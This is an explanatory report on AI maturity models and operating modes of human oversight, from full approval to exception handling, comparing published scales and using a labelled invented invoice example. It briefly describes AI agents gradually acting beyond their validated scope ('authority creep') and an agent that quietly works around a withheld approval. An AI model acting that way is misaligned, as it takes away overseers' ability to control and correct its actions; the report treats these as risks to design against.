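# AI maturity models and operating modes, from full human oversight to exception handling only

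## What AI maturity models and operating modes are

An AI maturity model is an ordered set of levels, each with criteria, for judging how developed an organisation, a process or an AI system is. An operating mode is a division of work between an AI system and its operators that sets who decides, who checks and when a person steps in. Modes range from the strictest, in which a person approves every output before it takes effect, to the loosest, in which a person sees only the cases that the system or a separate check on it flags.

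People easily confuse AI maturity with operating modes because they expect to check AI less as their organisation matures. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with eighteen senior practitioners in fields from defence to banking. Nearly all treated close human involvement as today's default, and many expected to move to lighter supervision later. One of them, a consultant on undersea vehicles, hoped to "incrementally release the human" as confidence in the system grew. That may be sensible, but how far to reduce supervision depends on the particular system and task, and a maturity score for a whole organisation contains little information about either.

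### Where maturity models come from

The maturity model began as a way for the US government to assess its software contractors. The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University started work on it in November 1986, with help from the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research body. *Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1* (Paulk, Curtis and colleagues, 1993) traces the idea to Philip Crosby's book *Quality is Free* (1979), which set out a grid of five stages in a company's adoption of quality practices. Ron Radice and colleagues at IBM, directed by Watts Humphrey, adapted the grid to software. Humphrey then took it to the SEI and added maturity levels.

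The SEI released the Capability Maturity Model (CMM) in 1991. It rates the process by which an organisation makes software, and a process counts as mature to the extent that it is "explicitly defined, managed, measured, controlled, and effective". The CMM has five levels:

1. Initial: the process is ad hoc, and success depends on individuals.
2. Repeatable: basic project management lets a team repeat earlier successes on similar work.
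3. Defined: every project works from a documented standard process, tailored to its needs.
4. Managed: the organisation measures its process and its products, and controls both by the numbers.
5. Optimizing: the organisation uses those measurements to keep improving.

These levels form an ordinal scale. Level 4 ranks above level 2, but it isn't "twice as mature", and the steps aren't necessarily equal in size. Paulk and colleagues warned that moving from level 1 to level 2 can take several years, and estimated about two years for each later step. They also noted that the SEI had published a questionnaire in 1987 as a simple tool for finding weak spots, but users too often mistook it for the model.

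Under the CMM's successor, Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI), an organisation can earn a single maturity level or rate each process area separately. For the second approach, *CMMI for Development, Version 1.3* uses the term "target profile" to mean a list of the areas to improve and the level to reach in each. A company might aim for level 3 in project planning and level 2 in managing suppliers. Companies with different profiles are hard to compare, so CMMI also has rules for converting a profile into a single maturity level. The same document gives a practical reason for moving through the levels in order. Many organisations collect the detailed data typical of level 4 too early, then can't interpret it because their processes and definitions are inconsistent.

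AI maturity models mostly keep this template. MITRE published one in 2023. Accenture (2026) and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI) launched another on June 8, 2026, and ISACA, the professional association that owns the CMMI Institute, has added AI material to CMMI itself. According to the announcement *CMU’s Software Engineering Institute and Accenture Release New Framework To Help Organizations*, the SEI's team reviewed more than 100 existing AI maturity efforts and found a lack of measurable criteria and inconsistent definitions of practices. Level 3 in one model may therefore differ from level 3 in another.

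Ladders appeal partly because they show an organisation both where it stands and which way to go, a combination that *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Maturity in Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises* (2026) considers well suited to AI adoption. Critics have objected since the 1990s that organisations rarely fit a single level, because departments work at different levels and seldom advance in the expected order. Bosch and colleagues came to agree. Two of them had published a five-level ladder in 2025, but the interviews persuaded the group that it hid more than it showed, and they replaced it with eight separate scales. They suspect that the single ladder survives largely because it is easier to explain to executives.

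### Organisation, process or system

A maturity level means little unless the writer says what it describes, which in most AI maturity models is an organisation. *The MITRE AI Maturity Model and Organizational Assessment Tool Guide* (Bloedorn, Kotras and colleagues, 2023) scores matters such as strategy, culture, governance and workforce training, using one multiple-choice question for each of 20 dimensions. An organisation at the top level keeps improving its AI projects and shares data and lessons across departments. An organisation's score doesn't measure how often any particular system makes a mistake.

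Other scales describe a process. *AI Application Operations* (2026) summarises Microsoft's scale for MLOps, the routine by which a company builds, releases and monitors machine-learning models. At level 0, people run scripts by hand and nobody tracks how the models perform. At level 4, the whole routine is automatic, including retraining. The scale measures automation of this routine, so a company could reach level 4 while a person still signs off every decision the models make.

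A single AI system can also be more or less mature. This depends on facts closer to engineering, such as what tests the system has passed, how good its data are, and whether anyone can reconstruct why it produced a given output. Of the eight scales used by Bosch and colleagues, five describe the system and three describe the organisation around it, including the skills of its staff.

Applying a maturity model to something it wasn't designed to rate produces odd results. *The Impact of Foundational Models on Patient-Centric e-Health Systems* (2025) applies a five-level model for organisations to individual health apps. To reach the middle level, "Operational", an organisation needs at least one AI initiative in production, dedicated funding, executive support and in-house expertise. A company can have all of these and still make an app that gives bad advice, so users learn little from the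 level about whether to rely on the app.

### Operating modes, operators and exceptions

An operator is a person who works with or watches the AI system while it runs and can change what it does. A manager who reads a monthly summary is not an operator in this sense, because the outputs have already taken effect by then. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses the word differently, only for a user who stays in charge of all planning and calls on the AI just for help.

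An exception is a case that goes to a person because it breaks a rule, falls below a confidence threshold or sets off an alarm. The idea is older than AI. In management by exception, usually credited to the engineer Frederick W. Taylor and a 1903 paper, managers look into departures from the norm and leave routine work to others. AI adds a difficulty because the system that did the work may also decide whether a case is unusual. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) distinguishes a checkpoint, where the system always pauses at a fixed step, from an escalation, where it pauses because it judges that it should not go on. The reliability of an escalation therefore depends on the accuracy of the system's judgment.

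The four operating modes, from most human checking to least, are these:

- Full oversight: a person checks and approves every output before it takes effect.
- Selective approval: the system carries out some classes of action alone and needs approval for the rest.
- Monitored operation: the system acts without approval while a person watches and can stop or correct it.
- Exception handling only: a person sees only the cases that the system or a separate check refers to them.

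A target operating mode is the mode a deployment's owners want it to reach, which may differ from the one it starts in. No standard defines the term, but similar concepts exist. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an assessment catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, sorts human involvement into four levels and has the assessor assign a desired level to each application according to its objectives. Many maturity models set no such target, so "our target is level 4" is ambiguous unless the writer specifies whether that is a level of maturity or of human involvement.

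SAE International's *J3016* (2021) is the best-known example of levels based on a division of work. It defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5, by what the system does and what is left for the person. At level 2, the system steers and controls speed, while the driver must watch the road and supervise throughout. At level 3, the system does all the driving, but the user must be ready to take over when the system signals for this or evidently fails. At level 4, the user is a passenger.

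*J3016* assigns levels to features, not whole vehicles, so one car can have a level 1 cruise control and a level 3 traffic-jam feature. Similarly, one AI product in an office or hospital can run in several modes, one for each task. Observation alone can't establish a level, because the level depends on the system's design and the instructions to the user, whether or not the user follows them. Likewise, a clerk who approves every AI output without reading it is still, on paper, working under full oversight, so someone has to check separately whether operators perform the duties their mode assigns.

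This gives an order for making decisions, because evidence about a system limits the choice of mode, the mode determines the operator's task, and the task determines what information the operator needs. Evidence comes first because, as Safin and Balta point out, people have fewer chances to correct errors when a system acts with less human involvement, so the system has to be reliable without them. Information comes last because someone who approves each payment needs the documents behind that payment, while someone who watches a stream of payments needs to see when the stream changes. A company therefore needs to choose a mode before it can tell which dashboard it needs.

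### Why maturity and autonomy are separate measures

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as browsing the web or editing files, as well as producing text. Feng and colleagues define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers design it to operate without user involvement. This makes autonomy a design choice, which they show by describing how one imaginary agent, with the same model, tools and request throughout, would behave at five levels of autonomy. Developers can require a very capable agent to consult its user before each action, or let a weak one run all day unsupervised if it only does arithmetic.

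A test of what a system can do doesn't measure how much it does alone. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that most evaluations of autonomy still rely on capability benchmarks. It also describes Feng and colleagues' proposal to measure how much user involvement an agent requests.

Maturity is also distinct from autonomy, and the two can diverge widely, as they do in two organisations that Bosch and colleagues studied. A retail bank has an explicit policy that a human must be in the loop for every AI system it uses. A national digital-services body lets AI agents help write requirements, code and tests, with people mostly overseeing them, and about 94% of its development staff use generative AI daily. It gives AI more autonomy than the bank does, but its written governance is less developed. Its formal AI policies are still unfinished, and its platform lead compared the situation to the "wild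 west". It does limit the harm a bad output can do by masking personal data so that the model never receives it.

Greater maturity sometimes cannot change the operating mode. A defence company in the same study works under a national law that requires human responsibility for lethal decisions, and its architect said the law, not the technology, was the binding limit. The MITRE model treats some restraint as a sign of maturity. Bloedorn and colleagues suggest that assessors look for evidence such as a policy on which decisions an organisation should never delegate to AI. They add that the highest level in every dimension may not be practicable or relevant. Safin and Balta similarly say that a low level of autonomy is often a deliberate choice that keeps someone accountable.

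The measures can arguably be tied more closely. *Defining AI Agents* describes a 2023 scheme by Morris and colleagues in which higher levels of autonomy become achievable as AI systems grow more capable and general. This is consistent with Feng and colleagues' argument, because the scheme concerns which modes are possible and their argument concerns which one a developer chooses. Bosch and colleagues propose a similar link for maturity, which they call the alignment hypothesis. It holds that problems arise when the authority an organisation gives to AI doesn't match the testing, data, containment and staff skills that support it, with too much authority creating danger and too little causing needless friction. They drew the hypothesis from eighteen interviews and leave it to others to test, but it is a plausible account of how the measures relate. Maturity limits how much autonomy an organisation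 can responsibly allow, but does not oblige it to allow that much.

### An invented example: approving invoices

Suppose a company's AI system approves or rejects 10,000 invoices a day and gets 2% of them, or 200, wrong. A reviewer costs $40 an hour. The company could have people check every invoice, which is full oversight, or only the 5% that the system flags, which is exception handling.

| | Every invoice | Flagged invoices only |
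|---|---|---|
| Invoices that people check each day | 10,000 | 500 |
| Errors among those invoices | 200 | 140 (70% of all errors) |
| Time per invoice | 3 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Share of those errors that reviewers catch | 80% | 90% |

All these numbers are made up. A real company would have to measure them, and the 70% would be the hardest to measure because it depends on how many errors are in the invoices nobody opened.

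## Reading a maturity model and what it says about oversight

The company with the invoice system could score itself on any of several published maturity models. Most would help it find weak spots in its planning, data or training, but few would help it decide whether clerks still need to check every invoice. A reader can judge what a model is useful for by checking what it rates, which dimensions it covers, what separates its levels, how assessors calculate the score and what evidence they need.

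### What to look for in a model

The MITRE model is a good one to practise on. It mainly rates whole organisations, but Bloedorn and colleagues say a department or project team can adapt it. They group its 20 dimensions under six pillars: responsible use, strategy and resources, organisation, technology, data, and performance. Each dimension has five levels (Initial, Engaged, Defined, Managed and Optimized), with a short description of each level.

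The dimension closest to human oversight is "Solution Monitoring". An organisation at level 1 has no systematic way to notice when a deployed system starts to go wrong. At level 3 it has defined one that covers inaccuracy, instability, discrimination, leaks of private data and security holes. At level 4 it uses the anomalies it finds to direct corrections, and at level 5 it also uses them to improve monitoring across the organisation. These descriptions don't specify who reviews the system's outputs or how many outputs they review.

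A team scores each dimension by gathering documents and debating the question, and its leader settles the answer. If several business units do the same kind of work, the organisation takes the level of the lowest one, unless a single specialised unit does that work for everybody. If four departments monitor their AI systems at level 4 and a fifth does so at level 1, the MITRE rule puts the organisation at level 1, while a simple average would put it at 3.4, so two scores are comparable only if assessors calculated them in the same way.

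Bloedorn and colleagues mostly suggest documents as evidence, such as policies, charters, staff surveys and audit results. They list test results under "Test and Evaluation", but only methodologies, practices and standards under "Robust and Reliable". This is partly why a MITRE score doesn't measure how often a system makes mistakes.

The descriptions of the levels also deserve a close reading. In the MITRE guide, the level 5 description for workforce development repeats the one for organisational structure word for word. It doesn't mention training or recruitment, so two careful assessors could easily disagree about what a level 5 training programme looks like.

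### Models of organisations and of design practice

appliedAI, a German company that helps businesses adopt AI, published a matrix for 2026 with nine dimensions and four levels, which it calls Experimenter, Practitioner, Professional and Shaper. Each of the 36 cells ends with a "failure mode", a typical way for an organisation at that level to go wrong. This is unusual, because most maturity models describe the top level as if it had no problems of its own.

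In this matrix, AI systems become more autonomous as the organisation matures. A Practitioner gives its agents limited autonomy and oversees them cautiously. A Professional runs them with clear oversight and can observe their individual actions. A Shaper runs them at scale, with firm constraints, and can undo their actions quickly. But no level determines an operating mode. appliedAI lists two failures that can occur among Shapers. One is "over-automation", where they push agents into work for which the constraints and human oversight are not yet sufficient. The other is "automation without governance", where oversight of riskier work does not keep up with the speed of automation.

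These are sensible warnings, partly because the top level seems likely to encourage the problem. appliedAI describes Shapers as organisations whose staff ask by default what they can automate. The matrix is an example of what practitioners worry about, but it contains no data on how often these failures happen.

*Responsible AI Maturity Model* (Vorvoreanu, Heger and colleagues, 2023) sets out Microsoft's model of how well an organisation identifies and reduces the harms its AI could do. Its 24 dimensions are based on interviews and focus groups with 90 people, and each has five levels, from Latent to Leading. For monitoring, a team at level 1 relies on signals such as user complaints, which perhaps nobody reviews systematically. At level 4 it systematically analyses risks including overreliance, where people accept AI outputs they should have questioned. At level 5 it also has plans for failures,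 such as shutting down or replacing a component. A company could do all of this in any of the four operating modes.

The Microsoft team advises against an overall score, because dimensions differ in importance and depend on one another. A level 5 in tooling, for example, doesn't have the same effect as a level 5 in leadership and culture.

A model of human-centred design rates something narrower, which is how far an organisation designs its AI around the people who use it. Winby and Xu (2025), in *Human-Centered AI Maturity Model (HCAI-MM)*, describe five levels:

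1. Initial: AI projects start without input from users.
2. Developing: some projects include user interviews, surveys and basic usability tests.
3. Defined: the organisation has formal processes for involving users and for ethical review.
4. Managed: it measures the quality of its human-centred design and acts on the results.
5. Optimizing: users help to design the systems, and the organisation regularly updates them in response.

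Some of the metrics would be useful to anyone building a screen for operators. At level 3, Winby and Xu suggest measuring how often users complete a task, how long they take, and how well they understand the system's predictions. Other metrics track progress through their own design method, such as the percentage of its start-up phase that an organisation has completed. A company that used another method would struggle to report those, even if its interface were excellent. Winby and Xu want people to keep "supervisory control" over AI and to understand the reasons for its actions, but they don't tie any level to a particular division of work.

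### Levels of supervision

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, rate supervision itself. They use "control" for measures taken before or during operation to prevent failures, and "oversight" mainly for later review and for governance. "Supervision" covers both. Their five levels are:

1. The team has not defined the risks, or uses supervision methods without measuring or understanding how they address them. It publishes no documentation. Manheim and Homewood call any controls at this level "safety-washing", because they give false assurance.
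2. The team publicises its methods but has a patchy view of the risks, and the methods miss important ones. It often claims wrongly that oversight covers a risk, or that the risk is not yet serious enough to need safety measures.
3. The team correctly and publicly matches supervision methods to risks, drawing on a suitable variety of sources. It still lacks a full process for considering and monitoring every important risk.
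4. The team also analyses trade-offs, chooses appropriate measures and publishes them along with the model. But it does this only in some phases of development, or lacks continuous monitoring and reviews planned in advance.
5. The team addresses all appropriate risks that it has found, as well as those disclosed for similar systems. It publishes its measures before even internal deployment, watches for new uses and risks, and prepares for the risk that remains.

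Manheim and Homewood adapted these levels from Microsoft's dimension for mitigating risks. In the original, a team moves up by understanding its risks better, matching measures to them, and acting at more stages of development. The adaptation adds public documentation. That makes sense for a company that sells a powerful model, but a company with an internal invoice tool would stay at a low level without it, however well its clerks caught errors. For such a tool, an assessor could reasonably accept documents that an outside reviewer has checked, which Manheim and Homewood allow as support for claims about supervision.

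The levels don't set an operating mode either. A bank whose staff approve every loan recommendation could be at level 1 if nobody had worked out which errors the staff should catch. Manheim and Homewood similarly argue that the phrase "human in the loop" does not by itself demonstrate meaningful supervision.

The mode appears instead in their template for documenting each supervision method. A team fills in what the method is, when it operates, which risks it addresses, what people do, what conditions it relies on, how it can fail, and when someone will review it. They illustrate the need for review with a self-driving car whose safety plan assumes that a passenger can take over. If the owner starts using the car to transport children, the plan no longer works, even though the car hasn't changed. This template is probably more useful than the levels for choosing an operating mode.

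### Five generations of network operations

*From Reactive to Autonomous* (Malik, 2026) describes five "generations" in how engineers repair cloud networks and ties each to a human role and an authority to act. Malik works on the network behind Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The last column of the table below matches the generations to the operating modes used in this report.

| Generation | Who does what | Typical failure | Nearest operating mode |
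|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual | Engineers diagnose faults and fix them by hand | Key-person dependency: knowledge leaves with senior engineers | None, as there is no AI |
| 2. Scripted | Engineers diagnose the fault and choose a script, which carries out the repair | Script sprawl: thousands of scripts with unclear owners and too little testing | None, as there is no AI |
| 3. Rule-based | The system acts when preset conditions hold, and engineers handle the rest | Brittleness: rules fail silently on faults that nobody anticipated | Exception handling only |
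| 4. AI-assisted | AI recommends repairs, and engineers decide and carry them out | Recommendation fatigue: engineers ignore the AI after too many suggestions or false alarms | Full oversight |
| 5. Autonomous | AI agents diagnose and repair approved types of fault, while engineers audit them and set policy | Authority creep: agents gradually act beyond the scope that engineers have validated | Exception handling only, with audits |

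A later generation can need more human checking than an earlier one. Engineers handle only exceptions in generation 3 but approve every action in generation 4, because the rules in generation 3 act only on conditions someone wrote down, while the AI system in generation 4 also makes recommendations about faults that no rule covers. Malik notes that generation 4 is slower than generation 3 on familiar faults, because the repair has to wait for approval. A company would therefore do better to run both generations side by side, keeping its reliable rules for familiar faults and using AI recommendations for the others. Malik recommends a similar mixture, with fixed procedures for well-understood problems and people for unprecedented ones.

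Malik also lists signs that an organisation is ready for each step:

- From 1 to 2: software can carry out more than 80% of device operations, written procedures exist for more than 60% of incident types, and engineers spend more than 20% of their time on automation.
- From 2 to 3: event data arrive within 30 seconds, automated tests cover more than 70% of scripts, and reviews after incidents look for chances to automate.
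- From 3 to 4: the organisation has over six months of structured data on its network and on the outcomes of repairs, has set accuracy thresholds for its models, and has access to data scientists.
- From 4 to 5: there are several independent safety layers, a scheme for extending the AI's authority as it earns measurable trust, and an endorsement from leadership.

The first three steps include numbers, but the last step, where engineers stop approving each repair, has none. Malik considers it the most consequential step and describes it as a problem of trust. An organisation using this list would have to set its own error limits for the last step.

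The account of production use is more detailed than most. Malik's organisation began between generations 2 and 3, with over 12 million devices and about 3,000 incidents a day. Engineers took an average of 10.2 hours to resolve common types of incident. The organisation spent three months standardising its rules, four introducing AI recommendations, five moving to autonomous repair and six extending it. During the recommendation phase, 94% of the AI's recommendations were right. If that rate applied to all 3,000 daily incidents, about 180 recommendations a day would be wrong.

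By the end, the agents handled 47 categories of incident, up from 12. They resolved 96.6% of qualifying incidents without human help, in about five minutes each, and engineers got back 40% of their on-call time. Malik reports that autonomous actions caused no incidents in the two most severe classes.

These results make it plausible that autonomous repair can work in a large network, but the headline improvement of 122 times compares different sets of incidents. The 10.2 hours covers common incidents in general, while the five minutes covers only those that the agents resolved alone. Malik advises starting with frequent, simple incidents, so the agents probably had easier cases. The safety record also leaves out less severe incidents. The organisation started partway up the scale, so its experience doesn't test the first step. This is one company's description of its own work, in a field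 where software can often verify a repair within minutes and reverse a bad one. By contrast, a bank can't find out as quickly that it refused a loan to someone who would have repaid it.

### Which models set an operating mode

Some consultancies separate the two questions explicitly. Deloitte's *The value beyond the hype* describes maturity levels from 0 to 3, then three ways for people and AI to work together. In one, machines run predictable, high-volume work and people oversee exceptions. In another, AI performs routine actions while people guide, validate and intervene, which Deloitte recommends for work that is regulated or requires judgement. In the third, people lead creative or strategic work with support from AI. Deloitte calls these "design choices", not maturity levels. In this paper, TOM stands for "technology operating model", not target operating mode.

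One weakness of this scheme is that it introduces the choice only between levels 2 and 3, even though a company at level 0 with a single pilot project already has to decide who checks the outputs.

| Model | What it rates | Levels | Does a level set an operating mode? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloedorn and colleagues (MITRE) | An organisation's adoption of AI | 5 | No |
| appliedAI | An organisation's use of AI | 4 | No, but higher levels involve more autonomous agents |
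| Vorvoreanu and colleagues (Microsoft) | Responsible AI in an organisation and its teams | 5 | No |
| Winby and Xu | Human-centred design practice | 5 | No |
| Manheim and Homewood | Supervision of an AI system's risks | 5 | No, but a separate template records what people do |
| Deloitte | An organisation's use of AI | 4 | No, the organisation chooses it separately |
| Malik | Operation of a cloud network | 5 | Yes |

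### Do levels push everyone to climb?

Critics of maturity models often complain that numbered levels make the highest one look like the goal. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Maturity in Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises* adds that many models equate progress with scale and sophistication, which penalises small firms that make modest but effective use of AI. It also cites studies in which organisations slipped back in some areas while advancing in others.

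The usual reply is that an organisation can set its target below the top. Bloedorn and colleagues tell leaders to choose a long-term target for each dimension according to their mission, and Vorvoreanu and colleagues accept that level 5 may not be desirable for everyone. This answers the objection in principle, but in practice the pressure to move up remains, because the MITRE guide's advice on moving between levels covers only upward moves. Malik describes organisations that neglect safety infrastructure as "permanently stuck" at generation 4, and lists "worst-case fixation" among the barriers to progress. Attention to the worst case may be excessive for a faulty network switch, but it is appropriate for a system that sets drug doses. An organisation that stops at generation 4 for that reason has made a sound decision, and should record the reason so that a later assessor doesn't mistake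 it for a lack of progress.

### Does self-scoring flatter?

Organisations usually score themselves, and they have reasons to be generous. The best available evidence comes from *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (Reuel, Connolly and colleagues, 2025), a survey in which researchers at Stanford University and the consultancy Accenture asked senior executives at 1,000 large organisations about two kinds of maturity. Organisational maturity covers matters such as policies, risk processes and training. Operational maturity covers specific safeguards in AI systems, such as measures against bias or attacks.

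On organisational maturity, 63.4% of the organisations reached "Managed", the fourth of five levels, and 8.9% reached "Optimized", the fifth. On operational maturity, the figures were 6.0% and 0.8%. No organisation reached the top level in both. Reuel and colleagues warn that this gap could give people a false sense of security about how prepared a company is.

Part of the gap may come from the scoring. Each answer about organisational maturity earned 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 points, while a safeguard earned 100 points if it was fully in place and 0 otherwise. An organisation halfway through everything could therefore score about 50 for maturity and 0 for safeguards. The researchers also asked only about safeguards against risks that executives had identified as relevant, so an organisation lost no points for a risk it had overlooked.

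Executives supplied both sets of answers, and nobody inspected the systems. The survey therefore can't measure how much self-scoring inflates the results, although its authors acknowledge that surveys tend to attract overly positive answers. It does give a good reason not to assume that a high governance score means the safeguards work. Vorvoreanu and colleagues recommend an easy precaution, which is to have leaders and team members score the same dimensions separately and to treat disagreement as a sign of room for improvement. They also warn against using scores to punish people, which would presumably make the answers less honest.

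### Have researchers validated the models?

Few studies have tested maturity models against results. *A Value-driven Approach for Software Process Improvement* (2021) summarises earlier reviews of software development models, including one in which only 7 of 61 studies reported any validation. *Artificial intelligence maturity model* (2021), a systematic review, found that most research on AI maturity models concentrated on developing new ones, with or without empirical validation.

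"Validation" can also mean little more than consultation. *Evolving AI Risk Management* (2024) presents a maturity model based on the risk framework of NIST, the US standards agency. Its developers tested it on a convenience sample of start-up leaders, investors and ethics experts, including NIST staff who had worked on the framework, and left case studies for later. Such trials can reveal confusing questions or missing topics, but they can't establish that organisations with higher scores have fewer failures. In *Towards a Responsible AI Organizational Maturity Model* (2025), Microsoft researchers call their 24 dimensions an "initial step" towards a maturity model.

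Gang, Choi and Kim (2026), in *AI maturity and firm performance*, come closer to testing maturity against outcomes. They argue that earlier models misspecified the theory behind AI maturity, and they measure maturity separately from the factors they expect to produce it. They report evidence that strategy comes first as maturity develops. However, they study business performance, and a profitable company can still have operators who miss the AI's mistakes. To validate a maturity model as a guide to oversight, researchers would have to compare organisations at different maturity levels and count the harmful errors that got past their operators.

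## The operating modes from full oversight to exception handling

A maturity level rarely determines how much of an AI system's work people check, so an organisation has to describe its operating mode directly. A usable description covers who starts an action, who can block it, when a person acts, how many cases they see, and what happens if they do nothing.

Management by consent and management by exception differ in what happens when no one responds. Under management by consent, the system acts only after a person approves, while under management by exception it acts unless someone objects. If the clerks at the invoice company all go home early, a system that needs their consent stops paying bills, and suppliers soon complain. A system that works by exception keeps paying, and a wrong payment may go unnoticed for months.

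The table compares the four modes for that company, with one made-up number added to the earlier example. Of the 10,000 daily invoices, 800 are for more than $5,000 and need a clerk's consent under selective approval.

| | Full oversight | Selective approval | Monitored operation | Exception handling only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts a payment | The clerk, by approving the system's proposal | The clerk above $5,000, the system below | The system | The system, except for flagged invoices |
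| Who can block it | The clerk | The clerk, above $5,000 only | The clerk, if quick enough | The clerk, for flagged invoices only |
| When the clerk acts | Before every payment | Before some payments | During or just after a payment | After the system flags an invoice |
| Invoices the clerks see each day | 10,000 | 800 | A stream of 10,000, with time to open a few | 500 |
| If the clerk does nothing | The system pays nothing | Large invoices wait and the system pays the rest | The system pays everything | The system pays unflagged invoices, while flagged ones wait or follow a preset rule |

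### Full oversight

Under full oversight, the system prepares an action and carries it out once a person approves it. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) call this person a gatekeeper in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, which discusses AI in critical infrastructure such as power grids and transport. They recommend mandatory approval for decisions such as how to restore service after a failure, where a mistake could do major physical or social harm.

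Under full oversight, work can go no faster than people can review it. Reviewing 10,000 invoices a day at three minutes each takes 500 hours, the work of about 63 clerks on eight-hour shifts. A company with fewer clerks may be tempted to let them approve batches of 200 with one click. This would no longer be full oversight, because the clerks would be approving payments without checking each one.

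Similarly, when a person approves a plan and the system then takes fifty actions to carry it out, whoever runs the system still has to specify an operating mode for those actions.

### Selective approval

Selective approval sorts actions into classes in advance, for example by amount, recipient, or reversibility. The person sees every action in the classes that need approval and none of the others.

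Before the agent starts, the user whom Feng and colleagues call an "approver" can list the actions that need approval, such as anything involving a login screen. The agent then works alone until it reaches one of these actions or gets stuck. Feng and colleagues think this suits work with many low-stakes decisions, but they point out that an agent told to seek approval for "consequential" actions may struggle to tell which ones qualify.

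In practice, selective approval differs from exception handling in how easily the company can verify that clerks saw every invoice they should have. If the rule is that clerks see every invoice over $5,000, the company can check the amounts. But whether an invoice is "unusual" is a judgement, and if the system makes it, clerks see only the invoices the system flags.

Withholding approval doesn't always stop the work. In one of Feng and colleagues' illustrations, an agent writing an economics report asks the user for a key to a data-analysis tool. If the user doesn't supply one, the agent changes its analysis to avoid the tool. This produces a different report, so an agent should record when it works around a missing approval.

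### Monitored operation

Sharma and Pursiainen consider the line between monitored operation and mandatory approval the most important, because in monitored operation a supervisor can override the system but isn't part of the decision. They recommend supervision for predictive maintenance and for steady operation, where the system is stable but might misread a physical anomaly.

The person needs enough time to notice a problem and stop it. If the invoice system spread its payments over an eight-hour day, it would make one about every three seconds. A clerk couldn't read them all and would have to watch totals and patterns instead. Balancing the load on a power grid can take milliseconds, so Sharma and Pursiainen leave that to full automation with built-in safeguards.

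Designers can give people time to intervene by adding a veto window, in which the system announces an action and waits briefly before carrying it out. This still counts as management by exception, because the action goes ahead unless someone objects. The window is of little use if it is shorter than the time a person needs to review the action, such as ten seconds for an invoice that takes three minutes to read.

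The power to intervene also varies. The "observer" at the top of Feng and colleagues' scale can read the agent's activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, but can't correct the agent or change its direction. With only that switch, a clerk who spotted one wrong payment would have to either let it through or stop all the other payments too. Monitored operation works better if the operator can pause or reverse a single action.

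### Exception handling only

Exception handling combines management by exception with management by consent. Ordinary cases proceed unless the operator intervenes, while a referred case usually waits for the operator's consent. The operator's inaction can therefore mean that no case needed attention, that a referral is waiting for an answer, or that the system failed to refer a case it should have, as the invoice system does with 60 wrong invoices a day.

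Designers also have to decide what happens to a referred case that nobody answers. It can wait, expire, go to somebody else, or default to the less harmful outcome. An unpaid invoice can usually wait until morning, but a moving car can't, so an SAE level 4 system has to bring the car to a safe condition by itself if no one responds.

A separate check can refer some cases to a person. Draft guidance from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, includes such a check for advanced automation. According to the blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), the draft distinguishes "remote oversight", where a person intervenes only when alerted, from "delegated oversight", where an independent system imitates a watchful human. A separate system might catch errors that the first one can't recognise, though only if the two don't share blind spots.

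### How the published scales compare

The oldest of the well-known scales comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on the remote control of undersea vehicles. Its ten levels, in the form that later writers usually give, are these:

1. The person does everything without help.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
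4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time to veto the action, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it judges that it should.
10. It acts alone and ignores the person.

Consent ends at level 5, and exception begins at level 6. The person may see the same suggestion on the same screen at both levels, but if they don't answer, the system takes no action at level 5 and goes ahead at level 6.

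Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, asked which functions a system should automate and how far to automate each. They applied the levels separately to four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. The invoice system might do nearly all the acquiring and analysing, leave the decision to a clerk, and then make the payment automatically. To give the whole system a single level, an assessor would have to average the four levels or pick one of them.

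EASA's levels are the newest in their current form. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) defines four:

- Level 0: AI gathers and analyses information, with no direct contact with the end user and no link to decisions.
- Level 1: AI assists people in gathering information, analysing it or making decisions.
- Level 2: AI decides or acts automatically under human oversight, in cooperation or collaboration with people.
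- Level 3: AI operates with limited or no human intervention in real time.

The level 3 guidance is still a proposal. EASA (2026) released it in June as Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper and took comments until August 12. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* also describes sub-levels. At 1A the AI improves what a person perceives, and at 1B it helps the person decide. At 2A it works towards the person's goal, and at 2B the person and the AI share a goal. At 3A a remote person can step in when alerted, and at 3B no person is involved.

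The table below gives the nearest match for each mode. Many of the matches are loose.

| Scale | Full oversight | Selective approval | Monitored operation | Exception handling only | Outside the four modes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | 2 to 5 | 5 for some actions, 6 or above for others | 6 and 7 | 4 or 5 for referred cases, 8 or 9 for the rest | 1 and 10 |
| Parasuraman and colleagues | A person decides, and the system may do the other three functions | The class of action determines who decides | The system may do all four, and a person can step in | The system does all four, except in referred cases | Work in which no function is automatic |
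| SAE driving levels | None | None | 1 and 2 | 3 | 0, 4 and 5 |
| EASA | 1B | None | 2A and 2B | 3A | 0, 1A and 3B |
| Feng and colleagues | Operator | Approver | Collaborator, consultant and observer, each in part | Approver, when the agent is stuck | None |
| Sharma and Pursiainen | Human in the loop, for every action | Human in the loop, for high-impact actions | Human on the loop | None | Fully automated, and human in command |

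Some of these mismatches come from the work each scale was written for. Driving is continuous, and nobody could approve each turn of the wheel, so the SAE levels have no equivalent of full oversight or selective approval. Someone who says an office system is "like level 2 driving" is describing monitored operation, even if they mean that a human approves everything.

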